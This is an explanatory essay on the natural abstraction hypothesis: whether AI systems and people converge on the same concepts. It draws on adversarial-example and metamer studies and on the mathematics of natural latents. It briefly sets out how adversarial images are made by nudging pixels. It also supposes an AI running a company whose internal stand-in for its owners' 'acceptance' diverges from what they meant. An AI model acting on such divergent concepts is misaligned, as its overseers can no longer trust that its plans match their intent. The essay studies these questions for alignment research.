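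The two sides also disagreed about image-recognition networks. The critic looked at ordinary photographs that the networks of the time got wrong and found most of the mistakes unlike human ones, though it was understandable that a network might mistake dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. The opponent blamed narrow training, which let networks do well despite bad high-level features. The critic then proposed comparing the networks with small children, who also have limited data. If the networks' features were simply bad, children's concepts should be bad in similar ways. If the two differed and neither was better in every respect, there would be more than one set of concepts at the same level of ability.

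### Where the views make different predictions

Concepts from the natural sciences are a poor test of Yudkowsky's position. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on Wentworth's research, claims that energy, volume and number of particles are the right summary of a gas for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Yudkowsky could accept this, because these quantities don't depend on the mind using them. Finding the concept of temperature inside an AI would count against the slogan in item 33, but not against his 2024 comment.

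In his comment, he predicts that researchers who look inside a capable system will find close matches for concepts like electron, worse matches for concepts of action, and the worst matches for the system's judgements about its own thinking. In Wentworth's version of the pessimistic view, the mismatch should also grow as systems become more powerful. But if the world determines which abstractions are useful, the match should depend mainly on what a system has to deal with, so a system that works with people should keep a recognisable concept of betrayal as it improves. If the critic is right, two systems of about human ability could also have concepts that match neither people's nor each other's.

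Conversation alone will rarely show which of these views is right. Suppose the owners of a company tell an AI to run it in ways they would accept after long thought. While the owners can be asked, a system that predicts their answers well will seem to share their concept of acceptance, even if it makes those predictions by modeling molecules. When it considers a plan that no owner could understand, it has to rely on its own internal stand-in for "acceptance", which Yudkowsky's view implies could differ greatly from what the owners meant. To detect the difference earlier, researchers would have to examine the system's internal variables, or study programs that already exceed people in a narrow field such as chess or Go.

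## The case that convergence depends on shared conditions

Wentworth expects the world itself to lead capable minds to the same abstractions, while Yudkowsky doubts this holds for the concepts people care about most. On a third view, separately formed minds will form the same abstractions if they learn in similar surroundings, with similar equipment and for similar purposes, but their abstractions can differ if one of these conditions changes.

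### Sharks and dolphins

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, set out this view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). He borrowed the idea from convergent evolution in biology. Sharks are fish, dolphins descend from land mammals, and the extinct ichthyosaurs were reptiles, yet all three have much the same body shape. Each needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and water resists every swimmer in the same way. The shape also depends on the backbone, which evolved only once and which all three inherited. Squid hunt in the same seas without a backbone and look very different from sharks.

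Kulveit expects two learners to arrive at the same abstraction when they have similar data, face similar pressures, attempt similar tasks and have few good solutions to choose from. Some pressures act on every mind. Computation uses energy, so any mind benefits from compression, or describing the same things with less information. An animal trying to catch a falling apple, for example, needs little more than the apple's position and momentum. Arithmetic compresses too, because a mind that knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and for coins. Kulveit therefore expects something like the concept of an object in animal brains, vision networks and even video compression software.

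The surroundings that minds can share come in layers. Every mind in the universe has the same physics. Fewer minds share the human scale, which centres on lengths of about a metre, times of about a second and masses of about a kilogram. Senses form another layer, since an animal that relies on sonar will form some concepts that an animal with good eyesight lacks. The last layer is human language and other human data. If aliens landed on Earth, the concepts they had in common with people would depend on which layers they shared:

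| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they should have |
|---|---|
| Physics | numbers, geometry, approximate objects, causes, changes of viewpoint |
| Physics, a similar scale and similar ways of acting | the above, and solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles, agents, markets |
| All of this, and study of Earth or of human data | the above, and apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

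Minsky argued that we could talk with aliens because every problem-solver faces the same limits, so his argument covers roughly the first row of the table. Kulveit adds that neural networks are in a sense alien minds already among us, and that those trained on raw photographs form a concept of an apple. But people took those photographs, so the networks belong in the last row. Wentworth would predict the same result for a different reason, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

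A superintelligence that began as a language model would also start in the last row, but it might not stay there. If it built its own sensors, worked in microseconds and learned mainly from its own experiments, it would share fewer layers with people than the language model it began as. On this view, it would keep the concepts of number and object, but its makers could not count on it to keep other human abstractions.

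Kulveit separates Wentworth's claim about convergence from his claim that the world has short summaries. He accepts that minds converge but treats this as a fact about learners under shared pressures. Two networks might agree because no other abstractions work well, or because engineers built and trained them in the same way. Most evidence of convergence fits both explanations. The difference matters to him chiefly because agreement that results from similar design and training could be real but fragile, and he worries that this may be true of a language model's concept of "good".

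### What an agent wants

In the more sceptical *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argued that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the systems are similar, not because of the world. He supported this by varying one condition at a time. If two agents are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.

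Harwood expected defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to say that such cases don't count because the hypothesis only concerns minds that receive similar data. He therefore designed a game in which two agents have the same data and senses but different goals. The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. Each agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it.

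The first agent scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. It could store 72 rules, one for each combination of square and colour. If its designers penalise long programs, it will do better with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which reduce the list to four rules. The second agent scores for white squares on the rim and black squares in the central four-by-four block. Under the same penalty, it would form the concepts "rim" and "middle", and the first agent's concepts would not help it.

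Harwood concluded from cases like these that the hypothesis must be limited to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With all of these conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that convergence requires only one of these conditions, which is that agents deal with mostly the same environment. Different senses slow convergence, but capable agents overcome this. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they discovered both and now use them every day. (Another participant pointed to Tadoma, a method by which people who are both deaf and blind follow speech through touch.) The defender said that the hypothesis would be false if differences in goals or constraints kept capable, general-purpose agents from converging. On this account, an environment contains a definite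 set of natural abstractions. A narrow agent uses some of them, and an agent that can do nearly anything needs nearly all of them. Without them, it would either make mistakes or have to simulate the world in detail, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

This reply gives the hypothesis more content than Harwood's version, because it predicts that agreement should grow with capability. It also explains what is unusual about his game. One square's colour gives no information about any other's, so no grouping of squares helps an agent predict the board, and only the goals make one grouping better than another. The atoms of a gear, by contrast, move together regardless of anyone's goals.

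Someone else in the discussion imagined both agents on the same board. Each would then need the other's concepts to predict which squares the other was about to flip, but would use them only for prediction. The first agent would learn what a rim is but still wouldn't sort its own squares by it, much as people can learn to read the dances honeybees use to direct one another to flowers without using them to find food.

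Harwood's argument is therefore strongest for concepts whose boundaries depend on a purpose, such as "chair". Yudkowsky also expects less overlap on these concepts. The argument's strength depends on how much abstractions change as goals change. Alex Altair, a fellow researcher, suggested to Harwood that small differences in goals should produce only small differences in abstractions, so only a very contrived goal would produce very strange ones. Harwood found the idea promising but knew of no work that had measured this relationship.

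### The world as people have recorded it

A related argument is that current AI systems agree with people, and with one another, partly because people made everything these systems learn from. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human vision, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. People also choose what to photograph, write about and keep. If a vision model and a language model both have a concept of a car, that may be because people photograph cars and write about them.

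Adding more kinds of data would reduce, but not remove, the human influence on what an AI system learns. A system that learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as holiday photographs would be less tied to everyday human interests. But all of those datasets come from instruments that people designed using theories they already held. For example, physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, which their theory had predicted decades earlier.

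Physics may not supply a single set of concepts either. For many purposes, physicists can treat light as straight rays. But where ripples focus sunlight into bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need wave theory to calculate the actual brightness. Rays are still the easiest way to locate the lines. A mind with data from every scale could therefore end up with several sets of concepts, each useful in its own range, and two minds might divide the ranges differently.

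According to this argument, even describing the box of gas involves choices. Calculating a gas's entropy in classical physics requires dividing the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into small cells and counting them, but the theory doesn't fix the size of a cell. This choice matters little, because halving the cell size adds the same constant to a given sample's entropy in every state, which leaves the entropy changes that experiments measure unaffected.

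The argument is more convincing about present AI systems than about science, because scientific instruments often produce results their users did not expect. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, noticed X-rays in 1895 while studying something else. In AI, much of the agreement engineers see may come from their choice of training data. This agreement can be useful while that choice stays the same, but it gives little assurance about a system that collects its own data.

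### Images that fool networks but not people

The main evidence that convergence can be fragile comes from image recognition. By the 2010s, networks classified most ordinary photographs the same way people did. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph with changes that people hardly noticed, producing what is called an adversarial example.

To turn an image of an apple into an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for a wrong class, such as "toaster". The attacker then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process while keeping the total change within a strict limit. People still see an apple with faint noise, but the network classifies the image as a toaster with high confidence.

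Kulveit takes this as a sign that the network's concept of an apple was never quite the human one. The two concepts agree on natural photographs but differ under optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for inputs that score highly. Even without hostile intent, if someone adjusts an image to be as apple-like as possible in the network's terms, it also stops looking like an apple to people. Researchers have found comparable weaknesses in Go programs that beat every human player.

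The noise could have been a meaningless glitch. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it consists of real patterns that help to classify ordinary images. They defined a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

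E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the limit allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Furriness is a robust feature for telling cats from frogs, because no faint change to a photograph removes the fur. A feature is non-robust if it is useful for classifying images but a faint change can disrupt it. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally, since it only scores whether the network gets the label right.

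To find out whether non-robust features alone were enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that people would consider mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog a cat. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

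| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see in its training images suggests the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible dogs would have called every ordinary dog a cat and scored close to zero.

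Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether traces of visible features could explain these scores. He trained a simple classifier on the altered images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random labels, the classifier got 23.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, so some visible information had leaked into that set. With the fixed rule, it got 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the result in the last row, but the result with random labels partly reflects features that people also use.

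Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which engineers keep altering the training images to fool the network and teach it to give the right label anyway. They then made new images that kept the features this network relied on and made the other features useless for predicting the label. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than usual, which means that much of the usual weakness came from what was in the original photographs.

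Separately trained networks share these non-human features, so they have converged on abstractions that people do not use. An attack made for one network often fools another with a different design. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-rule images, attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

This counts somewhat against the idea that every capable mind will arrive at the abstractions that are useful and findable. It also partly meets the challenge in the 2020 discussion, where the critic claimed that there are useful groupings people cannot form. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. But people can detect some of what networks detect.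 When experimenters asked volunteers which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, they did better than chance on most of the images.

One defence is that non-robust features were never natural abstractions by Wentworth's standard, because he emphasises information that survives noise, and a small disturbance reverses these faint patterns. On this view, the networks learned them only because their task was to label still photographs. An animal that has to recognise a cat through rain, at dusk and from across a field could not rely on them. The defence is reasonable, but it concedes that whether a mind finds the natural abstraction can depend on its task.

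Useful patterns also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention some, made by another researcher, that contain no such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes networks' vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. Where superposition is the cause, an attack exploits this interference and would be weaker evidence that the network has an alien concept.

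### Images that a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial example contains a change that affects the network's response but not a person's. Researchers can also look for the reverse. A computer screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the eye cannot distinguish the mixture from pure yellow light. Scientists call stimuli that differ physically but look the same metamers.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage while it processed a photograph. They then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. If the network ignored only what human vision ignores, people should have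 recognised the new image too.

They tested metamers from ten vision networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets, on two groups of 22 and 21 people. Each person saw an image briefly and clicked on one of 16 categories. Metamers from the networks' early stages looked much like the original photographs. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance, about 6 per cent, although the networks recognised these metamers as easily as the photographs. Two speech networks showed the same pattern when 20 listeners tried to identify a spoken word from 793 possibilities.

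Feather and colleagues then tested possible causes by changing how the networks were trained. Four networks trained without labels, by matching different crops of the same picture, produced late-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognise. So did networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but adding random noise during training did not. In every network, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

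Resistance to adversarial attacks was a poor guide to human-like vision. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network withstood attacks did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised its metamers. A network can therefore resist attacks and still be insensitive to features that people need for recognition.

The metamers also complicate the result about shared features. People had the most trouble recognising the metamers that other networks also failed to recognise. This suggests that much of what each network ignored was specific to that network, rather than imposed by the world or a common training method. A believer in natural abstractions could call these quirks faults that better training would remove. Someone who shares Kulveit's view could answer that the networks had these quirks while performing excellently on ordinary images, as we would expect if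 their agreement with people were fragile. Nobody can compute metamers for a human brain in this way, so we don't know whether people have similar quirks.

### Several resolutions at once

If agreement depends on conditions, then giving a network more human conditions should make its concepts more human. People see an object from many distances, at various degrees of blur, through eyes that constantly make small jumps, whereas a standard network receives one sharp picture and one label. To make a network's input more like human vision, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave it four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and added noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.

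Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly represent it as a dog. The researchers combined the layers' predictions by taking a middle-ranking score for each class, instead of the average or the highest, so that an attacker could not change the result just by making one layer extremely confident.

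They report that, without adversarial training, the network classified about 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard set of attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it classified about 48 per cent correctly. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to about 78 and 51 per cent. The best earlier networks had mostly relied on heavy adversarial training to reach similar levels.

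These figures come from the researchers themselves and probably overstate how robust the design is. Random noise and voting can make a network's weak points hard for standard attacks to find without removing them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested the same design separately.

The appearance of the successful attacks bears more on the question of shared abstractions than their number does. Kulveit describes one attack that turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. People can see why each change makes the picture more like the new class. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet photographs converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, provided their design forces them to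 take several scales into account.

That conclusion may credit the network with too much. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks look meaningful to people, even against ordinary networks, if the attacker builds the change out of patches at several resolutions, so part of the effect comes from how the attacker searches and not from what the network has learned. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues required metamers to be smooth, people recognised those of a standard network more often, although the network was the same. The multi-resolution work still supports the idea that design and training conditions affect agreement with people, but it is weaker evidence that this particular condition is enough to produce human concepts.

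These experiments show how agreement can fail, but they all used image classifiers that are small and narrow compared with the general-purpose models of 2026, so they do not measure how far current systems diverge from people. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* (2026), Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at natural images, and they also describe the similarities as convergent evolution. But comparisons on natural images can miss the failures described here. Three of the networks whose metamers people could not recognise had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. *MAME*, which uses human feedback to search for metamers, also notes that many studies have found large differences in behaviour between people and advanced networks.

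### Whether the shared conditions are universal

The first reader to comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether it differs much from the hypothesis it was meant to replace. In this reader's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and every mind faces both. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, then saying that minds converge under shared pressures amounts to saying that they converge. Another reader made the point using evolution, arguing that wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow only certain ways to fly, so convergent wings and the physics of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon.

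The physics of flight still allows different designs. Birds fly with feathers, bats with stretched skin, and balloons without wings. Similarly, the image classifiers were under pressure to predict well with limited resources, yet they settled on features that people don't use. A defender can reply that labelling photographs is a very small part of predicting the world, and that the claim was always about agents with general abilities. Learning without labels did not remove this mismatch with people in the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, but those networks saw only still images. A better test would use systems that predict video, handle objects and move through the world.

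Readers also disagreed about whether similarity depends on the observer. If a concept is a cluster of similar things, someone has to decide how to measure similarity. Two colours can be close together when a computer stores them as amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart when it stores them as hue, saturation and lightness. A supporter of natural abstractions answered that the theory relies on information, which does not depend on such choices. They drew dots at random from two sources, then stretched and bent the whole picture until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still involved two sources, which a good enough statistician could recover.

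The example shows that changing the coordinates need not destroy a concept. It can still make the concept much harder to find, and the supporter admitted that these two sources were too hard for human eyes. All minds may be under pressure to save resources, but which abstractions this pressure favours depends on which operations a mind can do easily. The two hypotheses agree only if a good abstraction saves so much that differences in machinery hardly matter. That is plausible for numbers and solid objects, which save a great deal for almost any mind. If a concept saves only a little, two minds under the same pressure could easily choose differently.

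## What the mathematics of natural latents proves

The arguments for and against convergence rest mostly on examples, and both sides have good ones. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell try to settle part of the dispute by proof. They ask when an agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variables, however strange those are. This is translation in the sense used earlier.

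### Two agents and a pack of cards

The two agents, Alice and Bob, each model two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the combinations with its own latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob.

Suppose a dealer secretly picks either a red-backed or a blue-backed pack of cards. He draws a card, shows both sides of it, puts it back, shuffles, and draws again from the same pack. X₁ is the first card and X₂ is the second. Alice's latent variable is the colour of the pack, which meets two conditions:

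- mediation: the observations are independent given the latent variable, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ);
- redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The colour mediates because someone who already knows that the pack is red learns nothing about the second card from the first. It is redundant because the back of either card shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

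Many variables meet only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The full identity of the first card mediates but isn't redundant, because you can't determine it from the second card. A constant, such as the fact that these are playing cards, is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it doesn't explain why the backs match.

### Why Bob's variable must reveal the colour

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable that is redundant over them. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable. Let p be the probability that Λ′ has a certain value v, given that Λ has the value λ. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′,

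p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ)

The two observations are independent given λ, so this probability is the product of the separate probabilities that f₁(X₁) = v and that f₂(X₂) = v. Each of those is also p. Therefore

p = p × p

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Once we know the mediator, each value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Suppose Bob has never thought about packs and explains the cards by the dealer's mood. If a cheerful dealer always picks red and a gloomy one always picks blue, Bob can work out the colour from the mood. If a cheerful dealer picks red only nine times out of ten, mood doesn't mediate between the cards, because even when Bob knows the dealer is cheerful, a blue back on the first card should still change what he expects from the second. Bob's variable has to contain at least the colour to fully explain the connection between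 the cards.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's variable determines the other's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. Bob could use the first card as his latent variable, which trivially mediates because anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use the second card. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each card, which is the redundancy condition. If her variable also recorded the dealer's mood, it would still mediate, but a Bob who thought only about cards could not recover the mood from his own variable.

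This second theorem assumes that Alice's variable mediates. A reader of the web version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that without this assumption a constant would count, because anyone can translate a variable that carries no information.

The theorems partly answer Quine, who thought that two theories could fit all the same observations with no way to translate between them. If a natural latent exists, both agents' models contain it, provided that the models divide the observations into the same parts and that each model fully explains the connection between those parts. Quine's worry still applies to every other latent variable.

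### Coins and temperature

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error is how much the observations still reveal about each other given the latent variable. If the dealer kept the first card out of the pack, the second could be any of 51 cards instead of 52, which is an error of about 0.03 bits. The redundancy error is how much uncertainty about the latent variable remains after seeing one observation. With errors of ε_med and ε_red, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within

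ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, initially considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She records each batch's median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches with no error. The median is nearly redundant because it is almost always the same in both batches.

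The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the range where the batches might disagree covers about 6 per cent of the possible biases. In that range, the median from the other batch provides up to one bit of information, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell got 0.058 bits by summing over all the possible numbers of heads in the two batches.

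The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is looser than necessary because Carol can read the first batch's median directly from that batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, and the median discards that information. The bias does mediate, since it accounts for all of the correlation between the batches, but no batch determines it exactly.

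Temperature comes much closer to meeting both conditions. In a box of gas that has settled down, let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small, distant regions. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so someone who knew all their speeds could calculate the temperature of the gas to within a few millionths of a degree. Any other region would give nearly the same answer, which makes temperature redundant. It also mediates, because molecular collisions quickly destroy any finer relationship between distant regions. If an alien's model of the gas explained why distant regions are related, the model's variables would determine the temperature very closely, even if the alien had no concept of heat.

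How we group the observations also affects the errors. The proven bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so treating each of 1,000 rolls of a biased die as a separate observation gives a poor bound. Treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂ gives a much better one.

### What two observations have in common

Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation determines some shared quantity with certainty, like the colour of the pack, and the observations have no other connection. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, relates this condition to two older measures in information theory, the mathematical study of how to store and transmit information.

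In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can extract from separate observations while being certain to get the same result. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation for the information-theory program dit, describes this as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and must all write down the same symbol, making it as informative as possible. Gács and Körner's question is about redundancy. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked about mediation instead, looking for the simplest variable that makes the observations independent.

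Mutual information, the usual measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, always lies between the two. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Even slight noise separates them, as we can see by letting X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy that is sometimes wrong:

| Chance that the copy is wrong | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
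| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The Gács–Körner measure drops to zero as soon as the copy can contain errors. If heads can occur with either value of the copy, a rule that guarantees agreement must give the same output for both values, so it conveys nothing. Wyner's measure stays high because a full explanation must also account for the noise. For a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the simplest explanation is a hidden coin toss with two noisy copies, each wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time.

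The post's discussion compares this to two cameras filming an elephant from the front and the back. Each image reveals a lot about the other, but no detailed description is certain to be the same from both. To explain everything the images share, a model would need the elephant's exact position, including details that neither camera shows.

The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026), calculates how small the two errors can be together. It uses a looser measure of redundancy error, which is how much the second observation adds to what the first reveals about the latent variable. For any two observations and any latent variable, the errors obey

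r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

Here r₁ and r₂ are the redundancy errors for the two observations, m is the mediation error, and I is mutual information. The redundancy errors add up to the information in the latent variable beyond what the observations share, plus any dependence between the observations that the latent variable doesn't explain.

The sequel then works out the case in which the observations follow Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, with correlation ρ. If the latent variable must explain everything, the smallest possible redundancy error for each observation is

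½ log₂(1 + ρ)

The error rises towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.8, the observations share about 0.74 bits and the error is 0.42 bits. Leaving 0.05 bits of the shared information unexplained cuts the error to about 0.26 bits. For nearly identical observations, the best balance leaves about a fifth of a bit unexplained and an error of the same size.

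The half-bit also appears in Carol's experiment. Doubling the number of flips halves the variance in her estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information whether she starts with 1,000 flips, which give her about 4.4 bits about the bias, or a million, which would give her about 9.4. The sequel concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ somewhat from the human version. For a coin, the difference is in the last digit of an estimate and would rarely matter. It would matter more for a concept that carried only a bit or two in total.

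The same series predicts that as observers' views grow apart, their shared concepts will lose features one at a time. Weakly shared features will drop out completely, while strongly shared ones will remain. These calculations are exact only for Gaussian variables, and *Introduction*, the series' opening post, acknowledges that the world is not even approximately Gaussian. The equation for the sum of the errors, however, holds generally.

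A similar problem arises in factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer hidden traits from test scores. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, argues that the hidden factors are still not fully determined even when researchers know how many there are and have resolved the other standard ambiguities. Two researchers could therefore agree on the model and still assign different values to the same person's trait.

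One question about redundancy is still open. Wentworth and Lorell's measure is stricter than the sequel's because it counts all remaining uncertainty about the latent variable, including any randomness that neither observation could reveal. In 2025, they thought they had proved that whenever a latent variable does well on the looser measure, another does well on the stricter one. The proof needed the errors of a modified latent variable to stay within a fixed multiple of the original errors. A counterexample with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹ showed that no fixed multiple is enough. The proof therefore fails, but nobody has shown that the theorem is false. Wentworth and Lorell have offered a $500 prize for settling the question, and the 2026 series claims to settle the Gaussian case.

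### When agents almost agree

A more serious limit is the assumption that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows by counterexample that agents with nearly the same predictions don't always have nearly the same natural latents.

A sender puts a message of a million random bits into a communication line, and a receiver gets a million bits out. Alice is almost sure that the line works, so that the output equals the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken, so that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. If W is the distribution for a working line and B the distribution for a broken one, their predictions are

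Alice: (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) W + 2⁻⁵⁰ B

Bob: (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) B + 2⁻⁵⁰ W

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to compare two distributions, measures how much evidence an observation from one is expected to give against the other. Whichever agent is wrong gave the truth a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence here is about 50 bits in both directions, which seems small next to a million bits.

For Alice, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and she can read it from either end unless the line is broken. That unlikely case adds an error of about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob expects no connection between the two ends, so for him a constant is a natural latent, with a similarly tiny error. The two latents therefore meet the conditions almost perfectly but differ by a million bits.

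Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that small updates should sometimes change a person's concepts, since a single decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to divide up the brain differently. Another argued that Alice and Bob are not close in any ordinary sense, and that two AI systems trained on somewhat different data would be unlikely to differ in this way. A realistic agent might also keep separate models for the working line and the broken line. Alice and Bob would then have the same two models and disagree only about which one applies. If the line's condition is permanent, they would agree after watching one test message. The example is stronger evidence against this measure of closeness than against shared concepts between people and AI.

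*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial repair. Each agent builds a latent variable by resampling, replacing each observation with a fresh guess based on the other. Alice's variable nearly always contains the real message and rarely contains noise, while the reverse is true of Bob's. The two variables still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent variable implies about the message.

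A July 2024 addition to the post extended the repair to any two distributions. The bound on the disagreement grows with the number of observations, so it is useful mainly when there are few. According to a reply beneath the web version of *Natural Latents*, another version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, does tolerate approximate agreement.

### Condensation

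The theorems above each concern a single latent variable, but a mind has many concepts that depend on one another. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) develops a related theory for whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled as relevant to any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, whichever questions the visitors ask.

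Condensation favors notebooks that several answers can share. For instance, if fluid mechanics and population growth both use differential equations, a visitor who asks about both should need only one notebook on differential equations. Ordinary compression aims to make a file as short as possible, even if the clerk must unpack all of it to answer one question.

Suppose the data are 36 points on a sheet of paper, in four clusters of nine. The clusters all have the same shape and form two pairs, with the clusters in each pair close together. One way to store the points is to describe each in terms of all the earlier ones. This is efficient for retrieving the whole sheet, but looking up the last point requires fetching the other 35. Storing all the points in a single coded block is no better, because looking up any point requires reading the whole block.

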